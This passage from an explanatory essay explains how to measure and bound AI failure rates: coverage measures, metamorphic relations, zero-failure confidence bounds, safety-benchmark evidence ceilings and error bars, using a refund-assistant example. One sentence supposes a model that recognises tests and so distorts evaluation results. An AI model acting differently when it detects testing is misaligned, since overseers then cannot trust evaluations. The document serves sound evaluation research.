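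Those errors did not prove that higher coverage finds more faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that they were more likely found through the search for adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause mistakes. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated 2,095 test suites for eight image and driving networks, deliberately increasing neuron coverage. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive relationship between coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural. Harel-Canada and colleagues warned against making neuron coverage the goal of testing, though they did not call it useless.

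Other researchers have since designed more elaborate measures, but these also have problems. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examined a leading one, which is based on how widely neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite includes both original tests. The measure's designers had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, shuffling the same tests changed the result by up to 10.42%.

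In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models with up to 7 billion weights. They made small changes to the text of 5,000 inputs that a model had handled correctly. Some changes left the answer right, such as "How" to "Htow" in one example, and others made it wrong, such as "medicine" to "medicwne". If coverage reflected faults, the inputs that caused errors should have added noticeably more coverage than the harmless ones, but they added only 0.32% more. With BERT, an early language model, ordinary inputs had already activated every neuron at the lowest threshold, so further tests could not increase coverage at that threshold.

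The measures were better indicators of variety. Coverage rose in 26 of 33 configurations when the inputs were more spread out, and in 30 of 33 when they were more evenly balanced between categories. Ren and colleagues also found that using coverage to guide the search for new tests produced slightly more inputs that caused errors, an improvement of 3% to 5%. Neuron coverage could therefore help a tester notice that a suite is repetitive, though comparing the inputs themselves may take less effort. High coverage is still poor evidence that the suite would expose a serious failure.

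### Covering situations, tools and paths

A tester can also ignore the network's internals and measure coverage of the inputs. The retailer might list ten product types, six ways of pressing for a refund and five customer moods, which gives 300 combinations. The engineers could write one scenario for each. Scenario coverage is the share of the combinations that the suite includes. Measuring it would quickly reveal gaps, such as the lack of a scenario in which an angry customer claims that a manager already approved the refund.

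Whether such coverage predicts failures depends on how well the list matches the distinctions that affect the model's behaviour. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue that measures independent of a network's structure give more assurance when testers use them alongside structural ones. There is some evidence for one automatic version, in which a second network learns the features that distinguish inputs and the tester checks how many combinations of those features the suite contains. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection, but that may not hold for a list that the retailer's staff draw up by hand. If nobody thinks of customers who write in two languages, the suite can reach 100% coverage without including any, just as code coverage can reach 100% when the programmer has forgotten to write a rule.

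Scenario coverage is also a poor measure of how thoroughly each scenario has been tested. Kim and colleagues grouped a set of 10,000 test images into 40 clusters and found that 40 images, one from each cluster, represented the variety of the whole set as measured by those clusters. But passing on those 40 images would be much weaker evidence of a network's reliability than passing on all 10,000. Similarly, a single pass in the retailer's grid doesn't show how often the assistant would fail if many customers made the same kind of request.

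Agents have something closer to a program's structure, because they act in steps that a tester can record. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes measuring coverage of five things: the tools an agent uses, the paths it takes through a task, the states it reaches, the boundary cases it meets, and the models on which the tests run. If the refund assistant can look up orders, read the policy and issue payments, but none of the 300 scenarios leads it to issue a payment, tool coverage reveals the gap.

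Full tool coverage would still be weak evidence about the refund limit. Payments of $40 and $400 use the same tool, and an assistant that types a forbidden promise into the chat uses no tool. Path coverage is more detailed, but an agent can take a different path each time it runs the same scenario, so the figure varies. Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models, but the main results concern how efficiently a tester can detect that an agent has got worse, not whether suites with higher coverage find more failures. For now, coverage measures are best used to find parts of an agent's work that the tests have missed.

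### Testing relations between answers

In metamorphic testing, the tester states a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs and looks for violations, rather than counting what a suite has covered. In ordinary software, for example, a tester might check that a multiplier gives the same result for *a* × *b* and *b* × *a*. Bhardwaj recommends such relations for agents because there is often no single correct reply to compare with.

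One useful relation for the refund assistant is that rewording a request must not change the decision. The tester takes a scenario, such as a customer who wants $400 for a broken television, and writes several versions with the same facts. One might be blunt, another apologetic and a third full of typing mistakes. A person checks that none of them changes the amount, the order or anything else that matters under the policy. The tester then runs the assistant on each version and records whether it promised the money or referred the request to staff. If it referred the blunt customer to staff but promised the apologetic one $400, it violated the relation.

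The tester can detect an error without knowing the right decision, because two opposite decisions on the same facts cannot both be correct. Each violation is therefore an actual failure, rather than a sign that one might occur. Faghih and colleagues in effect ran a large test of this relation on factual and mathematical questions, and found many inconsistencies that average accuracy had hidden.

Random output complicates the comparison. Suppose the assistant promises the $400 in 10% of runs whichever version it receives. If the tester runs two versions once each, the chance that the decisions differ is

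$$2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

so the relation would appear to fail 18% of the time even though wording has no effect. The assistant does have a fault in this case, but the tester would misdiagnose it. To find out whether wording matters, the tester has to run each version many times and compare the rates.

Finding no violations is much weaker evidence. An assistant that promises $400 to every customer, however they phrase the request, satisfies the relation. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that less capable models can be highly consistent while giving wrong answers. The retailer could catch the $400 promise by adding a scorer that checks replies against the $100 limit. But it would still have tested only the wordings that somebody wrote, and it would need sampling to support a claim about the rest.

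## How far does a run with no failures reduce uncertainty?

Sampling lets a tester draw conclusions about conversations that nobody has tried, though only about how often they go wrong. Let *x* stand for everything the assistant has to work with in one conversation, such as the customer's messages, the order details and the retailer's instructions. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that it breaks the refund rule in that context. This might be 0 for a polite question about a $20 kettle and 0.3 for a customer who has argued for an hour. If *D*(*x*) is the share of conversations with context *x*, the overall failure rate is the average of *f* over all of them:

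$$p = \sum_x D(x)\,f(x)$$

The tester never sees *f* itself. A trial uses one context and gives one result, which is a failure with probability *f*(*x*) and a pass otherwise. The retailer has 300 such results from a function with more possible inputs than anyone could list. An evaluation is therefore a partial observation, and very different assistants could have produced the same results:

| Assistant | *f*(*x*) | Overall failure rate | Chance that 300 trials all pass |
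|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0 in every conversation | 0 | 100% |
| Erratic | 0.5% in every conversation | 0.5% | 22% |
| One weak spot | 100% if the customer quotes a manager's promise (1 conversation in 200), otherwise 0 | 0.5% | 22% |

The last column assumes that the retailer draws its scenarios at random from these conversations and runs each once. The erratic assistant and the one with a weak spot then have the same chance of a clean run (a run with no failures), because that chance depends only on the average of *f*. But they need different repairs, and a customer who discovers the weak spot can get a forbidden promise every time.

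*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses systems with weak spots of this kind. Outside the weak spot, the safe and unsafe versions give identical outputs, so a tester who sees only those outputs cannot tell the versions apart. If the weak spot covers a share *ε* of the test inputs, about ln(1/*η*)/*ε* random tests are enough to hit it with probability 1 − *η*. For a 95% chance of hitting a weak spot that covers 1 in 1,000 conversations, 2,996 tests are enough. The retailer's 300 tests would miss it 74% of the time.

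### What one pass shows about one scenario

The retailer knows even less about any single scenario, because it ran each one only once. An assistant that failed 95% of its runs on a scenario would still pass 5% of them, so at 95% confidence, a single pass rules out only failure rates above 95%. Ten passes in a row would lower that limit to 26%, and getting it below 1% would take 299.

This matters because *f*(*x*), which is always 0 or 1 for a deterministic program, can lie in between for a language model. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that it often does. Four open models, with 7 to 12 billion weights, each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices) at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests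 received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the overall result of the repeated runs 92.5% of the time.

Changes in temperature and inconsistency in the labelling model caused some of this variation. But even with the temperature fixed at 1, five runs produced conflicting labels for 13% to 24% of the requests. The strongest current models are much larger than these and may vary less.

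The settings also affect *f*(*x*). In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled a model's answers to one prompt. They got no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

### The bound after a clean run

All 300 trials together are much more informative about the overall rate *p*. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* trials all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. For 300 trials this is 74% at a failure rate of 0.1%, 4.9% at 1% and 0.2% at 2%. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean run would have had a chance of exactly 5%:

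$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With *n* = 300, the bound is 0.99%. The retailer can claim, at 95% confidence, that its assistant breaks the refund rule in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations of this kind.

There is a shortcut for mental arithmetic. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

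$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought to doctors' attention in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) complained that surgeons were still claiming zero complications for new keyhole operations after short series of patients. They applied the rule to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died because of an injured blood vessel. The upper limits on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations.

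The shortcut slightly overstates the exact bound. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Browne puts the excess at 7.8% for 20 trials. At 300 trials it is only 0.6%. In the same letter, Browne writes 0.95 instead of 0.05 in the exact formula, a mistake corrected in the reply. For the retailer, the incorrect formula would give a bound of 0.017%, nearly 60 times too low.

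The exact formula is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson method, which also handles runs with failures. If *k* of *n* trials fail, the upper bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

For 300 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.99% with no failures to 1.57% with one and 2.08% with two. Many programs instead report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end and has an upper limit of 1.22% after 300 passes.

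### What the calculation assumes

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, uses the same formula to put an upper bound on a detector's false alarm rate. According to the paper, the tester must choose the number of trials before seeing any results, and the trials must be independent draws from one population. Ten versions of the same story, for example, may provide less evidence than ten independent trials.

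Choosing the number of trials in advance matters because a tester who keeps trying will eventually get a clean run by chance. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the engineers ran the suite up to ten times and reported only the first clean run, they would have about a 40% chance of getting one.

The retailer's engineers wrote their scenarios instead of drawing them at random, so it is less clear which population the bound describes. One interpretation needs no random draw. Suppose the 300 scenarios have failure probabilities *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) to *f*(*x*<sub>300</sub>), with average *m*. The chance of a clean run is the product of the 300 pass probabilities, and a product like this is never larger than the same number of equal factors with the same average:

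$$\bigl(1-f(x_1)\bigr)\bigl(1-f(x_2)\bigr)\cdots\bigl(1-f(x_{300})\bigr) \le (1-m)^{300}$$

The 0.99% bound therefore holds for the assistant's average failure rate on these 300 scenarios, provided its runs are independent. To extend it to other conversations, the retailer has to assume that the scenarios are like a random sample of those conversations.

### How many trials a stricter claim needs

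A tester can also use the formula in reverse, to find how many passes a claim requires. Some proposals use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which applies to the average of any *n* independent results that lie between 0 and 1. It limits the chance that the observed average falls below the true one by *t* or more:

$$P(\text{shortfall} \ge t) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

After a run with no failures, the observed failure rate is zero, so the shortfall is *p*. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 1.5/*p*<sup>2</sup>.

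| Claim at 95% confidence | Passes needed, exact formula | Passes needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 299 | about 15,000 |
| Less than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| Less than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 150 million |

Reducing the upper bound on the failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many passes under the exact formula and a hundred times as many under Hoeffding's inequality. This is because pass-or-fail results vary very little when failures are rare. The exact formula accounts for this, while Hoeffding's inequality uses a looser bound that also holds for results that vary as much as coin tosses. For the retailer's 300 passes, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 7.1%, compared with 0.99% from the exact formula.

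*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) bases a proposed safety certificate on Hoeffding's inequality. Its tool averages robustness scores between 0 and 1, so the formula for a run with no failures does not directly apply. But the paper suggests using the inequality to plan tests for a failure probability of one in a billion at 99% confidence, which would take about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> trials. For a plain count of passes and failures, there is no good reason to prefer Hoeffding's inequality to the exact bound.

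### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct upper bound. Suppose 100 retailers each run 300 trials of an assistant that breaks the rule in exactly 1% of conversations. About five will see no failures by luck and calculate a bound of 0.99%, just below the true rate. The others will see at least one failure and calculate a bound of 1.57% or more, which is correct. If the true rate were 0.9%, the method would never be wrong, since even a run with no failures gives 0.99%. That is why the definition is worded as an error in *at most* 5% of repeated evaluations.

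Before testing, the method has at least a 95% chance of giving a correct bound. Afterwards, the bound is either right or wrong, and the probability that it is right depends on what else the tester knows. A bound of 0.99% therefore doesn't mean that this particular assistant has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 0.99%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to misinterpretations, lists that inference as a common fallacy. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes it to confusing what is known before the data arrive with what is known afterwards.

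Suppose the retailer bought its assistant in a market where half the products fail in 2% of conversations and the other half in 0.1%. The worse product has a 0.23% chance of completing 300 conversations without a failure, and the better one has a 74% chance. After a clean run, the probability that the retailer has the worse product is 0.3%. If 99 in every 100 products were the worse kind, that probability would be 24% after the same clean run, although the bound would still be 0.99%.

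A bound on the failure rate also does not limit the number of future failures. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) reports that people have wrongly interpreted the rule of three as a limit of three events in a future series. If the retailer's true failure rate were 1%, equal to the upper bound, the next 300 conversations would contain more than three failures about 35% of the time.

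### Adding what the tester already knows

A retailer that wants to state the probability that its assistant is safe needs a Bayesian calculation. This starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing the tester's beliefs about *p* before the test. A common choice is a beta distribution, whose parameters *a* and *b* behave roughly like counts of earlier failures and passes, respectively. After *n* new passes, the parameters become *a* and *b* + *n*.

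With *a* = *b* = 1, every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start. After *n* passes, there is a 95% probability that *p* lies below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)} \approx \frac{3}{n+1}$$

For 300 passes this is again 0.99%, but the agreement depends on the prior. Another standard choice for someone who claims to know nothing, *a* = *b* = 0.5, gives 0.64%. Both priors assign a 50% probability to the assistant failing in more than half of its conversations, which hardly anyone would believe of a product close to launch.

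Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, therefore recommend a prior based on real knowledge. In their example, 167 patients receive a new dye for medical scans and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the old dye caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and if doctors expect the new one to be similar, the limit falls to 0.11%.

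Most of that improvement comes from the prior. Before anyone has received the new dye, the prior in the example already gives about an 88% probability that the risk is below 0.11%. A retailer could justify a prior like that with results from earlier versions of its assistant. If the prior were based on optimism instead, the result would mostly reflect that optimism. The retailer should at least publish the prior and show how the answer changes under other reasonable ones, as Winkler and colleagues advise in their reply to the letters.

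They also warn against treating an upper bound as a best estimate. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, in a programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. Using the rule of three for the false-alarm rate put the chance that she had the disorder at less than 2%, while their own best estimate of that rate put it at about 5%. The cautiously high false-alarm rate had given false reassurance about the disorder.

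### Comparing two failure rates

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another, without needing a prior. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. To see how well 300 passes distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, the retailer calculates

$$\frac{(1-0.005)^{300}}{(1-0.01)^{300}} = \frac{0.222}{0.049} \approx 4.5$$

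The clean run is about 4.5 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. If the retailer had considered the two rates equally likely, it should now give the lower one a probability of 82%.

For rates ten times smaller, the same 300 passes are almost useless:

$$\frac{(1-0.0005)^{300}}{(1-0.001)^{300}} = \frac{0.861}{0.741} \approx 1.16$$

Here the probability of the lower rate rises only from 50% to 54%, because a run of 300 with no failures is the most likely outcome under both hypotheses.

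The 95% bound also has a more direct meaning as a likelihood ratio. Eddings pointed out in his letter that a run with no failures is exactly 20 times more probable at a failure rate of zero than at the exact bound. For the retailer, any failure rate above 0.99% would make its result at least 20 times less probable than a rate of zero would.

### How much evidence can existing suites provide?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses these ratios to work out what well-known safety suites could show. Kaur defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. A clean run is the best possible result for a claim of safety, so it sets the ceiling. For the retailer's 300 tests, the ceiling is 4.5 for distinguishing a 0.5% failure rate from a 1% rate, and reanalysing the results cannot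 raise it.

The ceiling depends on the rates that the tester compares. Kaur mostly compares a rate with half that rate, because developers often claim improvements of about that size. If the retailer compared 1% with 0.1%, its 300 passes would favour the lower rate by 15 to 1. For Kaur's comparison, these are the numbers of passes needed to shift the odds by various factors:

| Rates compared | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
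|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Which column to use depends on the stakes. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the system is safe, it should require evidence that shifts those odds to 100 to 1 in favour of safety.

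Kaur also calculates how often a system with a given failure rate would pass a whole suite without a single failure, and calls this the false-certification probability. It is simply (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The table applies that formula and the exact bound to five of the suites:

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean run if the failure rate is 1% | Chance if it is 0.1% | Upper bound after a clean run |
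|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (safe prompts) | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | below 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

Most of these suites are large enough to detect a system that fails once in 100 prompts, but none can reliably detect one that fails once in 1,000. Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are informative about common failures but far too small for rare ones, which seems right.

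The figures, however, depend only on each suite's size and are calculated as if the prompts were independent, although suites often contain families of similar prompts. A failure also means different things in different suites. On XSTest's safe prompts, it means refusing a harmless request, while on SafetyBench it means answering a multiple-choice question incorrectly. The 59.4% "false certification" figure for AdvBench is the chance that a system with a 0.1% failure rate gets a clean run, not the chance that a system with a clean run is unsafe. Calculating the second probability would require a prior.

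### When a clean run outweighs a failure

When the claim is that a system never fails, one failure is stronger evidence than any number of passes, as people usually assume. For claims about failure rates, Kaur shows that the comparison depends on the rate and the number of trials. If 520 prompts are used to compare failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run favours the lower rate by 13.7 to 1. A run with one failure favours it by only 6.8 to 1, so Kaur describes the clean run as the stronger evidence.

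One failure in 520 trials also favours the lower failure rate, because a tester would expect about five failures at a rate of 1%. If one of the retailer's 300 trials had failed, the result would still favour 0.5% over 1% by about 2.3 to 1.

With 520 trials, a single failure is evidence for the higher of the two rates only when that rate is below about 0.27%. Below about 0.13%, it is stronger evidence for the higher rate than a clean run would be for the lower. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, for instance, one failure favours the higher rate by 1.54 to 1, while a clean run favours the lower by only 1.30 to 1.

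### Checking that the suite can detect a failure

All of these calculations assume that an unsafe system would fail the tests at the stated rate. A suite with easy scenarios or a poor scorer might give a clean run whatever the system does. Kaur therefore separates two probabilities. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a trial records a failure if the system is unsafe, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance if it is acceptable. After *n* passes, the likelihood ratio in favour of the acceptable system is

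$$\left(\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}\right)^n$$

A team of experts might make 90% of unsafe systems fail, but only 10% of acceptable ones. If they try and find no failures, the odds that the system is acceptable rise by a factor of 9. A fixed suite would need about 4,400 passes to shift the odds that much in the comparison between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the experts would also make 85% of acceptable systems fail, an unsuccessful attempt raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The whole attempt counts as one trial, however many prompts the experts use, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

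To measure *q*<sub>1</sub>, the tester needs a positive control, a system known to have the fault. The retailer could make one by telling a copy of its assistant to promise whatever refund a customer demands, then run the same 300 scenarios on it. The original clean run would be more credible if the scorer flagged failures in most of them, and worthless as evidence if it flagged none. Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build such reference systems but almost never report how often their tests detect the fault in them.

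A positive control can make the suite look more sensitive than it is. An assistant instructed to break the rule will probably do so openly, in words that any scorer would recognise, whereas a real failure may be a vague half-promise late in a long conversation. A model that recognises tests could cause the same problem. Measuring *q*<sub>0</sub> is even harder, because it requires a system that the tester already knows to be acceptable.

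### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay framework allows an inconclusive verdict as well as pass and fail, because a small sample may not settle a claim either way. The tester chooses a minimum pass rate, runs the agent repeatedly on a scenario and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is at or above the minimum, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise.

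Suppose the minimum is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its trials. AgentAssay uses the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well for small samples, and the recomputed results are:

| Trials | Passes | 95% interval for the pass rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

An ordinary test report would show a 90% score and a pass in all three rows.

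When the required pass rate is high, AgentAssay's rule can require more passes than the one-sided exact bound does. If the retailer requires 99% and treats its 300 passes as one sample, the exact bound just meets the requirement, but the Wilson interval starts at 98.7%, so the verdict under AgentAssay is inconclusive. The retailer would need 381 passes to meet the rule. The choice of method can therefore change the verdict, so the method, like the threshold, has to be fixed before testing.

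AgentAssay also gives each scenario its own verdict. A suite fails if any scenario fails, and passes only if every scenario passes. With one pass on each scenario, the retailer would get 300 inconclusive verdicts. Showing that every scenario fails less than 1% of the time would take 299 passes on each, or 89,700 trials in total. Whether those trials are worth running depends on whether the retailer cares about the average conversation or every kind of customer.

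After an inconclusive verdict, a tester may want to keep running trials until the answer changes, but this would invalidate the fixed-size calculation. For this situation Bhardwaj adopts the sequential probability ratio test, which updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops when it crosses a limit chosen in advance. If the retailer compares failure rates of 0.5% and 1% and accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, the limits are 19 to 1 either way. The test then ends in a pass after 585 trials without a failure. Each failure doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate, and it takes another 138 passes to offset it. Five failures in the first 100 trials would end the test in a fail.

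A trial that produces too little relevant data should count as neither a pass nor a failure. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, evaluated a fault detector on a simulated system with 24 components under three levels of demand. In 17 of the 72 combinations, the system produced too little relevant data, so they reported an abstention instead of a pass. The detector raised no false alarms among the 20 components they could assess. From this they reported an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, which met the 20% limit they had set beforehand.

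The retailer should look for similar gaps in its 300 transcripts. If 40 of the simulated customers gave up before asking for money, the assistant had no opportunity to break the rule in those conversations. Excluding them leaves 260 passes and raises the upper bound from 0.99% to 1.15%.

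## How precise is an evaluation score?

When some trials fail, a suite produces a score instead of a clean run. Suppose the retailer also wants to know how often its assistant correctly answers everyday questions, such as when a parcel will arrive. The engineers pick 200 questions at random from old customer emails and run the assistant once on each. It answers 180 correctly, a score of 90%.

A different 200 emails would probably have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical distance between such a score and the true rate, meaning the rate over all the questions that the engineers might have picked. For a score *p* from *n* independent trials, it is approximately

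$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 percentage points. If *n* is large, about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The retailer's 95% confidence interval is therefore 90% plus or minus 4.2 points, or 85.8% to 94.2%. Because *n* is under a square root, halving this margin takes four times as many questions. A margin of one point would take about 3,460.

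Much of the current practice in AI evaluation goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Its statistical methods were already standard in other sciences, but AI developers mostly published scores without them. Miller recommended reporting a standard error with every score and showed how to adjust it for related questions, repeated runs and comparisons between models. Developers have been slow to follow these recommendations. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 review, still describes adoption as uneven.

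### Small suites and perfect scores

The formula fails when every trial passes. With *p* = 1 the standard error is zero, so the interval for the retailer's 300 successful refund trials would run from 100% to 100%, although the exact method allows for a failure rate of almost 1%. The formula is also unreliable for small suites, where a score of 19 out of 20 gives an interval from 85.4% to 104.6%.

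The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the factor of 1.96 in a 95% confidence interval when the sample is large. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals by simulating 80,000 evaluations, each with between 3 and 100 questions, of models whose true accuracy they knew. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

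Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For 19 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 76.4% to 99.1%. For the retailer's 180 out of 200, it is 85.1% to 93.4%, which is close to the simple interval. Their objection to the simple interval therefore matters most for suites with tens of questions and for scores near 0% or 100%. Miller's formulas assume a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept them for suites with thousands, so the two papers conflict less than the title of the second suggests.

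Bowyer and colleagues also consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval too wide. That is a reasonable objection when measuring accuracy, but when the retailer wants an upper bound on broken refund promises, an interval that is slightly too wide is safer than one that is slightly too narrow.

### Choice of questions and randomness of answers

A tester can measure separately the two sources of uncertainty that Hughes distinguished, the sample of questions and the model's varying answers. Let *x*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the assistant answers question *i* correctly. Miller splits the variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, into these two parts:

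$$\text{variance of score} = \frac{\text{variance of } x_i \text{ between questions} + \text{average of } x_i(1-x_i)}{n}$$

An erratic assistant and a patchy one, as in the earlier example, could both have a true score of 90%. The erratic one would have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, while the patchy one would always get the same tenth of the questions wrong.

| | Erratic | Patchy |
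|---|---|---|
| Variance between questions | 0 | 0.09 |
| Variance from random answers | 0.09 | 0 |
| Standard error, 200 questions run once | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Standard error, 200 questions run ten times | 0.7 points | 2.1 points |
| Standard error, 2,000 questions run once | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |

Repeated runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the answers. They make the erratic assistant's score three times as precise but don't improve the precision of the patchy assistant's score, because that assistant gives the same results every time. Adding new questions makes both scores more precise.

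Real systems fall in between. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, so a third of the variance comes from the choice of questions and two-thirds from random answers. Running every question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. A tester should also average the runs of each question before calculating the standard error, because repeated answers to one question can't be counted as independent questions.

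Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeated runs. Suppose the questions in Miller's example are true-or-false and the model answers with a single token. At temperature zero, it would always get right the questions it previously got right more than half the time, and always get the others wrong. The variance between questions would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs could not reduce it. The tester would also be measuring a system that behaves differently from the one customers will use.

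Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much programming agents' scores vary from run to run. They ran each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects, ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature. The best and worst of the ten scores for each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

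One agent, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The standard error formula gives 2.1 points for that score on 500 tasks. Comparing the squares of the 1.5 and 2.1 figures shows that randomness in the agent's answers accounts for roughly half of the variance, and the choice of tasks for the other half. Some benchmark builders rerun the same questions and report only the variation between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects that this leaves out the variation from the choice of questions.

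Whether the interval should account for the choice of questions depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US government's standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the questions in a suite, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Only random variation in the system's answers makes benchmark accuracy uncertain, so the usual formula gives too wide an interval. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy, and repeated runs can narrow that interval. The retailer needs generalized accuracy because its customers will ask questions that are not among the 200.

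NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. These mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. They need more assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies between questions, but an evaluator can check some of these against the data.

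### When trials are related

Everything so far treats the questions as independent. Suppose the engineers built the 300 refund scenarios from 30 templates, writing ten variants of each with different products and names. An assistant that mishandles one variant is more likely to mishandle the others from the same template.

The intra-cluster correlation *ρ* measures how alike the results within a template are. It is 0 if one variant's result says nothing about the next and 1 if all the variants always give the same result. With *m* variants per template, the variance of the score grows by a factor known as the design effect:

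$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$$

At a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials carry about as much information as 300/1.9 ≈ 158 independent ones. Kaur warns against putting this effective number into the exact formula for a clean run, because that formula needs an actual count of independent trials. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate. For the retailer's clean run, this model raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.99% to about 1.4%.

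The right correlation varies enormously between suites. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at about 0.74 for school mathematics problems that share a template and about 0.03 for SWE-bench tasks from the same software project. If the retailer's templates behaved like these, its 300 trials would be worth:

| Correlation | Design effect with 10 variants | Equivalent independent trials |
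|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.27 | 236 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 |
| 0.74 | 7.66 | 39 |

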